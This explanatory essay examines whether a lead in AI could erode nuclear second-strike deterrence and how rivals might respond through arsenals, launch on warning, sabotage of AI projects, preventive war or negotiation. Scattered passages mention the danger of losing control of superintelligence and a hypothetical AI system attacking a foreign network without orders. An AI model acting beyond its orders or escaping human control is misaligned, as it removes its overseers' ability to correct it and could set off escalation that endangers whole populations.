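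Better software would not help an attacker against the deepest bunkers, some of which are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A cyberattacker usually has to get into a network well in advance and stay there unnoticed. If the defender finds the intruder, it can repair the flaw the intruder used and may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in their own systems. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country can replace a few large warning and communications satellites with many small ones, which are harder to disable.

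Retaliation may not need an order from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for the same situation. Accounts of it differ, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but in most of them it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the general staff did not respond.

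An attack on the command system is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a delay of minutes or hours could still help the attacker by giving it more time to destroy the remaining weapons. Silo-based missiles would be the most vulnerable to a delay because they have to launch quickly.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

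AI could help missile defences predict where a missile is going and tell real warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

The defences would still have to detect, track and hit everything within about 30 minutes. To recognise decoys, the software needs reliable data about them, which a rival has good reason to hide. Winter-Levy points out that a rival could also conduct its missile tests in misleading ways, so that the software learns from misleading data. The rival could then add more decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon.

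The main danger is still a defence that has to stop only the few missiles that survive a first strike. But China and Russia could watch such a system being built and would have years to respond.

### Why an attacker needs near-certainty

An attacker has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and silos at the same time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. If *p* is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the fixed cost of attacking, the attacker has to gain at least

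(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

The table shows the formula's results with *D* at 10,000, as in earlier examples, and *I* at zero. The calculation assumes that the attacker has the same chance of success against each type of force and that success against one does not affect its chances against the others.

| Chance of destroying each type of force | Chance of destroying all three | Gain needed to justify the attack |
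|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 3,717 |
| 95% | 86% | 1,664 |
| 99% | 97% | 306 |
| 99.7% | 99.1% | 91 |

In the earlier examples, conquest was worth 100. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of success against each type of force should still hold back, since the combined risk of retaliation is about 3 percent. If one breakthrough either worked against all three types or failed against all three, the gain needed to justify an attack would be about two-thirds lower. At 99 percent, it would be 101, still slightly more than the conquest is worth.

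An attacker would also struggle to estimate its chances of success. It could test a missile or a tracking program separately, but it could not rehearse the whole operation against the rival's real forces without seeming to start a war, so it would have to rely on simulations based on incomplete knowledge of secret systems. A tracking program with a perfect peacetime record might fail in a crisis, when the rival would move its forces and use countermeasures it had kept in reserve. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and risk American cities on that belief.

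Supporters of damage limitation don't think an attack has to succeed completely, because they see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. To Winter-Levy, how much damage a country would accept is a political question that technology cannot settle. A government already losing a major war might accept more risk than one considering an attack in peacetime.

### The case that a large lead could overturn deterrence

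According to Pimpale, an attacker would have to prevent launch on warning, destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the moral and political reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible and that the main obstacle has been cost.

For example, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country can defeat its rival's defences by building more missiles, at a tenth of what the rival spends. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the country building defences would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He adds that more accurate weapons with smaller warheads might reduce a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands,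 which could make leaders more willing to strike first.

Pimpale supports the cost estimate with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration took 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all this work for free, the companies would still have to pay for production, which took 31 to 51 percent, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

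That could happen if AI made components cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for engineering and testing. But some tests take a fixed amount of time, and Pimpale accepts that research would eventually have to wait for experiments. His assumptions about research are better supported than those about manufacturing, because AI has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics.

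In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into a working first-strike capability. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt it.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more sceptical about each method of attack on its own, but considers a combination more plausible, in which a first strike destroys most of the weapons and defences stop the rest. Its main argument is about the speed of change. Nuclear weapons protected their owners through earlier technological changes because each came slowly enough for rivals to adapt. The United States might have been tempted to strike first if it had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers.

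On this view, a deterrent gives its owner time, and its value depends on whether the owner can use that time. According to the essay, China will probably be able to protect itself because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay's forecast is that it will fall behind economically until it loses most of its influence or collapses. The smaller nuclear powers are the most vulnerable in this forecast.

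The prediction about Russia rests partly on the Soviet collapse, whose causes historians still dispute. The prediction is also mainly about influence. Russia could become very poor by comparison and still be able to destroy American cities. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but little power to coerce it.

### The case that deterrence would probably hold

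Edward Geist, who co-wrote a 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war, makes the fullest argument against the possibility of perfect surveillance in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains its two main reasons for doubting that more sensors and faster computers will reveal everything.

The first reason is deception. Some of the data will be wrong, and some of the errors will be deliberate. Software needs a rule for which reports to ignore, and it cannot get one from the same unreliable reports. The second reason is that the calculations may become too large. If 20 identical trucks drive into a cloud-covered area and 20 drive out, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match those entering with those leaving. Good software does not have to check every possibility, but the problem grows quickly as decoys and gaps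 in coverage increase.

Lin points out that the argument about calculation applies to the hardest cases. Many real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer can be good enough. Deception is a more serious obstacle, because if real launchers and decoys look the same to every sensor, no amount of computing power can tell them apart. The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test ways of hiding them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's view that AI may work as a "fog of war machine". RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) similarly recommends that the American military use AI for deception and protection against cyberattacks.

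Earlier predictions of complete surveillance also give reason for caution. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force said that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period is over, and countries can still hide mobile missiles.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They emphasise that a defender does not need equally advanced AI, since nets and decoys are cheap and simple. They also doubt that a government would use a first-strike capability even if it had one, noting that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb. That example is weaker than it looks, because the United States had few bombs in those years and its own planners doubted that an atomic attack would stop the Soviet army.

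### Where the two sides disagree

The threat depends largely on how big the lead in AI is and how long it lasts. Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that the first-strike capability he describes would take two to five years to build. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would have AI as good as the United States started with long before the capability was finished. The lead would have to grow, perhaps because the best AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that such rapid progress could change their conclusion, since a rival might not have time to adapt.

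The two sides also differ over how quickly a country could build what its AI designed. Winter-Levy expects testing, military planning and bureaucracy to slow this down even after a sudden breakthrough. The satellite industry's growth gives Pimpale some support. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the number of satellites launched each year rose from an average of about 100 in 2000–2010 to more than 2,800 in 2023, and a Starlink communications satellite costs only about $250,000. Interceptors and underwater drones have not gone through a similar change.

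The last disagreement is about whether concealment can keep up with detection. Pimpale thinks the country with better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another. Geist expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Existing studies favour that side, strongly for submarines and less clearly for mobile launchers, but they cover only technologies that engineers can already foresee. They are good evidence that better analysis alone will not disarm Russia or China. It is much less certain whether a lead of several years in AI, combined with very fast manufacturing, could do so.

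### Why doubts matter before any weapon exists

A rival would not know exactly how advanced the leader's AI was. It could photograph a missile factory but could not see how much a new program had improved the analysis of old satellite images. It might miss a real breakthrough or fear one that had not happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* observes that people often overestimate a technology when it is new, so false fears may be most likely in the early years.

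A country can also lose confidence in its arsenal long before anyone could sensibly attack it, because the attacker and the defender judge the same odds differently. In the table, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of success against each type of force has an 86 percent chance of disarming its rival completely. That is too low to make the attack worthwhile. But the rival would hardly feel safe, since it would face an 86 percent chance of losing its whole deterrent if the attacker miscalculated or became desperate and struck anyway.

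A country that feared losing its weapons might fire early in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as disarming attacks become more feasible, nuclear powers will have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. A summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), adds that governments worried about their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) see a similar danger in non-nuclear weapons that could paralyse a rival's retaliation, because such weapons may tempt one side to act first.

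Shorter procedures leave less time to catch mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If his superiors had believed that American AI could disarm them within minutes, they would have had much more reason to act on the computer's report.

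## How rivals would respond to a threatened deterrent

If Russia and China felt no need to ally against the United States because they could always retaliate, they should feel that need if they lose that ability. The nuclear explanation therefore predicts that they would do more to balance against the United States as an American lead in AI began to threaten their arsenals.

If the preponderance explanation is right, rivals might instead conclude that resistance was hopeless, because a lead big enough to endanger a second strike would be harder to overcome than the American lead of the 1990s. Under the benign-intent explanation, their response would depend on whether they trusted the United States with such power.

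Rivals could balance harder without forming a coalition. A threatened government wants quick, affordable protection, and since 2002 Russia and China have sought it mostly by developing new weapons of their own. If the threat came from AI, they could also interfere with the leading country's AI research before it produced any weapons. The table lists the main options and roughly how long each would take, based on past programmes and negotiations.

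| Response | Purpose | Time to take effect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and better hidden arsenal | More weapons survive an attack | Days for extra patrols, years for new silos and submarines | The leader builds faster and more cheaply |
| Launch on warning or automated launch | Missiles leave before an attack destroys them | Weeks or months, if the warning system exists | Nuclear war by mistake |
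| Catching up in AI | The lead disappears | Years, or less if spying succeeds | Both sides neglect safety |
| Alliance | Partners share costs, data and risks | Months to sign, years to build joint forces | Members leave the effort to others |
| Sabotage | The lead grows more slowly | Days, after long preparation | Escalation to war |
| Preventive war | Force ends the lead | Days to months | Nuclear retaliation |
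| Negotiated limits | Both sides keep a second strike | Usually years | Hidden violations |
| Submission | The weaker state avoids war | Immediate | Larger demands later |

### Larger arsenals and faster launch

A rival would probably start by protecting the weapons it already has, since it can send submarines to sea and missile trucks into the forest within days. The Cold War offers a precedent. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union responded with quieter submarines and longer-range missiles that let the submarines stay near home.

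According to Pimpale, building more missiles would also help at first, because the attacker would have to expand its forces until it was certain of destroying the new missiles too. But the rival would lose this contest if, as in the earlier example, the leader could stop a $1 million missile with a $100,000 interceptor. A $20,000 decoy that could draw one of those interceptors would give the rival the advantage again, so a poorer state would do better to spend its money on deception.

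New missiles also alarm other countries. China's build-up gives India a reason to expand its arsenal, and an Indian expansion would give Pakistan a reason to do the same.

A government with working radars and satellites could adopt launch on warning much sooner than it could build submarines. If the chance of a convincing false alarm were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be almost 10 percent. Pimpale expects states to accept more of this risk as soon as they believe AI may weaken their deterrents, even if nobody can yet disarm them.

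Some governments might automate part of the decision to retaliate. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in charge, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that all of them would keep their word. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system (Perimeter) as a precedent, and think automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would deter an attack on a country's leaders, since killing them would no longer prevent retaliation.

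However, an enemy might trick the system, or the system might miss something that people would understand. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that expected strictly rational opponents could have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

### Catching up in AI

Building more missiles would not reduce the American lead in AI. China could try to close the gap with its own research, but Russia would probably have to steal advanced AI or get it from China. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect spying to erase any lead quickly. But running a stolen model still takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American export controls limit China's supply.

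People usually worry that each side in such a race will neglect safety for fear of falling behind, and that one of them will lose control of what it builds. Whether the two could agree to slow down depends on what each prefers. RAND researchers suggest that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes it as a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table ranks the outcomes for one country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

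| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in whether racing alone is better than joint restraint, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it is worse. People who want to race assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it, and rivals might go to war to stop the project.

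This argument is persuasive if leaders take both dangers seriously. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which seems closer to the first column. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, but a threat to its nuclear deterrent would give it a strong reason to start.

### Sabotage and "mutual assured AI malfunction"

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to disrupt any project that seemed about to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence. This would deter anyone from starting such a project, since they could not expect to finish it.

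A state would increase the pressure in stages, starting with spying and cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and ending with physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a few suppliers control the best chips. They mainly want to deter AI research that runs without people, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

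Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it attacks before its rival has done anything violent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that this gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. He also doubts that either rival could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

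Governments would also struggle to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a rival's AI progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of being close to a dangerous breakthrough, and that spies would detect 80 percent of such cases but raise a false alarm in 20 percent of the others. After an alarm, the chance that the rival was close to a breakthrough would be only about 31 percent, so more than two-thirds of attacks prompted by an alarm would hit a project that was not close to one.

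Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to improve that information through inspections and regular talks about what each would not tolerate. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold, as American threats to retaliate for a devastating cyberattack seem to have done. The first reply is fair, but an announced policy of sabotage could still make misjudgements more common, because intelligence agencies would be looking for a reason to act.

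Iskander Rehman and RAND colleagues, including Mazarr, also object that a country would lose its AI programme whether it obeyed the threat or defied it and was sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project down and make the country spend heavily on protection. This is a good argument that sabotage would gain time, but a weaker argument that the threat of it would stop a determined country from trying.

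The time sabotage would gain depends on the speed of AI progress. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get so far ahead, since the two are only months apart.

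Pimpale lists sabotage among a lagging state's options but warns that it works only before the leader has trained AI that is good enough. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by damaging about a thousand centrifuges. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States has thousands. A rival therefore seems much more likely to interfere covertly, in ways the United States might blame on an accident, than to fire missiles at American data centres.

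### Preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose a government believes that, if it waits, there is a 30 percent chance that the leader in AI will use the technology to end its independence, a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is 30. Attacking the leader's AI industry now would bring conventional losses of 20, so attacking looks better even though the government thinks the disaster will probably never happen.

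If the leader promises restraint, and the government believes the promise enough to put the danger at 10 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 10 and attacking no longer makes sense. The table includes two further complications.

| Situation | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 30 | 20 |
| A promise the government believes | 10 | 20 |
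| A promise it thinks is as likely to be false as true | 20 | 20 |
| No promise, but an attack would only halve the danger | 30 | 35 |

The third row shows that, with these figures, the government should wait only if it thinks the promise is more likely to be sincere than not. In the last row, the government loses 20 by attacking and still faces a 15 percent chance of losing 100.

None of these figures includes nuclear retaliation. If a nuclear war meant a loss of 1,000 and the attack had a 5 percent chance of starting one, the expected loss from attacking would rise by 50, and waiting would be much better in every row. A preventive attack on a nuclear power makes sense only to a government that thinks the alternative is close to national extinction, or that its target will not dare to retaliate.

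Rendall and colleagues see other reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy a rival's AI programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

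Researchers disagree widely about the risk of preventive attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would make war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI infers from RAND's work that the danger grows if leaders believe in powerful AI, so experts who warn governments about the technology may also make an attack more likely.

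Russia may be more tempted than China to go to war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' systems. Russia has the weapons to threaten a catastrophe but little chance of catching up, so it would gain less from waiting.

### Submission

A government could also give in. With the figures above, accepting any demand that meant a loss of less than 20 would be better than attacking, and the leader might do so to avoid a war. For example, Russia might give up its claims on its neighbours, or China might accept Taiwan's independence.

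The leader could ask for more the following year, when its AI was better still. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a shift in power can turn bargaining into war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and can do. The weaker state will not accept a small loss now if it expects the next demand to be unlimited.

In the past, nuclear weapons limited such demands. Winter-Levy says a state can pressure a nuclear-armed rival only up to a point, because threatening its territory or its government risks nuclear war. Without a second-strike capability, the rival would lose that protection. Germany and Japan have lived for decades with an American superiority they could not resist, but they have done so as allies under American protection. Russian and Chinese leaders would have to submit to a government they see as hostile.

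A government would also be giving in too early if countermeasures could still protect its arsenal. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks some countermeasures would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. A government is therefore unlikely to submit completely before trying less drastic ways to protect itself.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

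Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could protect itself from a preventive attack by reassuring its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They identify two problems. First, the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when the United States would have much more to gain from breaking it and less to fear from angering other countries. Second, the people in charge may change, and a rival that trusts the current president may not be able to trust the next one, who might become more ambitious once domination was within reach.

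The usual ways of making a promise credible work poorly here. A president who breaks a public promise normally loses some trust at home and abroad, but American voters might not mind, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion. Spending money to prove good intentions also works poorly, because an aggressive government would gladly do the same. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from delaying an attack until it is too strong to resist.

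Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that the United States would lose if it broke its word. But if domination were worth 100 to an aggressive government, a deposit of 20 would not restrain it. A deposit that looks enormous today could also become trivial if AI causes rapid economic growth.

A stronger measure would be to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' independence. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that the United States had no other system in a secret data centre. Even a system that behaved as promised might help invent a civilian sensor that could also find submarines.

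The United States may not need to reassure a rival completely, however. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would be unsure whether AI could give anyone such dominance, whether the United States would achieve it, and whether it would then use its power to destroy others. If the rival puts these chances at 80, 75 and 50 percent, multiplying them gives the 30 percent danger in the example. Waiting becomes the better choice when the danger is below 20 percent, so the United States would only have to persuade the rival that the chance of it using its power this way is less than one in three.

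Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises could achieve even this, and say American assurances would not comfort Russia. Mazarr thinks a formal American and Chinese commitment not to attack each other's AI programmes would be a useful start, but not enough on its own. He would rely more on making each society able to withstand an attack. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy similarly aims to make the American AI industry more resilient.

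Mazarr expects AI to advance through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no country would gain total dominance at any single moment. If he is right, rivals will have time to see whether the United States keeps its promises. If AI advanced very fast, they would have little evidence for judging that.

### Could a coalition keep up?

Waltz argued that countries do not gain strength by combining their nuclear arsenals, because an arsenal's strength depends on its quality. This is partly true of AI as well, since two countries with second-rate models do not get a first-rate one just by forming an alliance. They can pool chips, electricity, money and engineers, but only if they trust each other with their secrets.

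China and its partners may still have too little computing power even if they combine it. If the leader had 100 units, China 40 and its partners 10 between them, the coalition would have half as much as the leader. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would be much more useful partners because they make many of the world's memory chips and chipmaking machines, but all three are American allies. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the developing world. These partnerships could bring China customers and diplomatic support but would do little to protect its missiles.

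An alliance could improve survivability more directly if Russia shared its radar data with China, or if each country promised to retaliate for an attack on the other. But neither has been willing to risk its own destruction for the other.

Members would also be tempted to leave the effort to others. Suppose a countermeasure costs 20 and would reduce the expected losses of three threatened states by 15 each. Together they would save 45, more than the countermeasure costs, but no state would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the other two. The problem is extreme for sabotage, because delaying an American project would protect every rival, while American retaliation would fall only on the state that caused the delay.

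The United States could encourage these divisions by offering one member trade or access to its AI, much as Napoleon made separate deals with his enemies. But a reckless project might drive away some American allies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that allies would have good reason to worry about automated AI research, since they would suffer too if nobody could control the result.

A coalition might form too slowly to be useful. Negotiating the NATO treaty took about a year, from March 1948 to April 1949, and the alliance's military headquarters did not start work until 1951. If a lead in AI took several years to become a first-strike capability, rivals would have time to sign a treaty and begin sharing data, but if it took only a few months, they could do little more than raise their alert levels.

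Governments would also have to agree that the danger was real, which would be difficult because AI progress is much harder to see than an army crossing a border. By the time the evidence convinced everyone, it might be too late to slow the leader down. A coalition is therefore more likely to form after a rival has taken its own military measures than to replace those measures.

### Negotiated limits and the US–China talks

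A treaty could limit what would make a disarming attack possible. Pimpale mentions satellite constellations, missile interceptors and the computing power used for military research. Satellites and large data centres are fairly easy to see, but counting them would not show how good the software was. Pimpale mainly doubts that the leading country would have a motive to agree, since it would give up an advantage and get little in return. Patell and Guest's argument partly resolves this doubt, because the leader has an interest in not being attacked. RAND researchers also think some cooperation would benefit both countries, but expect it to require careful diplomacy.

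American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider consultations as candid and constructive. President Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the written statements that came out of the visit, in which both governments establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promise a communication channel for incidents. The quoted passages don't limit what either country may build. The United States calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place by November, while China calls it "AI" and says the exchange will be "in November".

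The results of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November are less definite. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a clear difference between them on the same day.

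American officials also said the leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. According to both governments, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

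The incident channel could help if, for example, an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders and the other government had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. A promise of human control would reduce the danger of automated launch, if both sides kept it. But it would not protect a rival's ability to launch a second strike, because AI could find the rival's submarines and a president could still give the order to sink them.

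The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips for China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese planner worried about an American lead in AI would probably pay more attention to those controls than to the guardrails, because the controls are already in force and are meant to preserve that lead.
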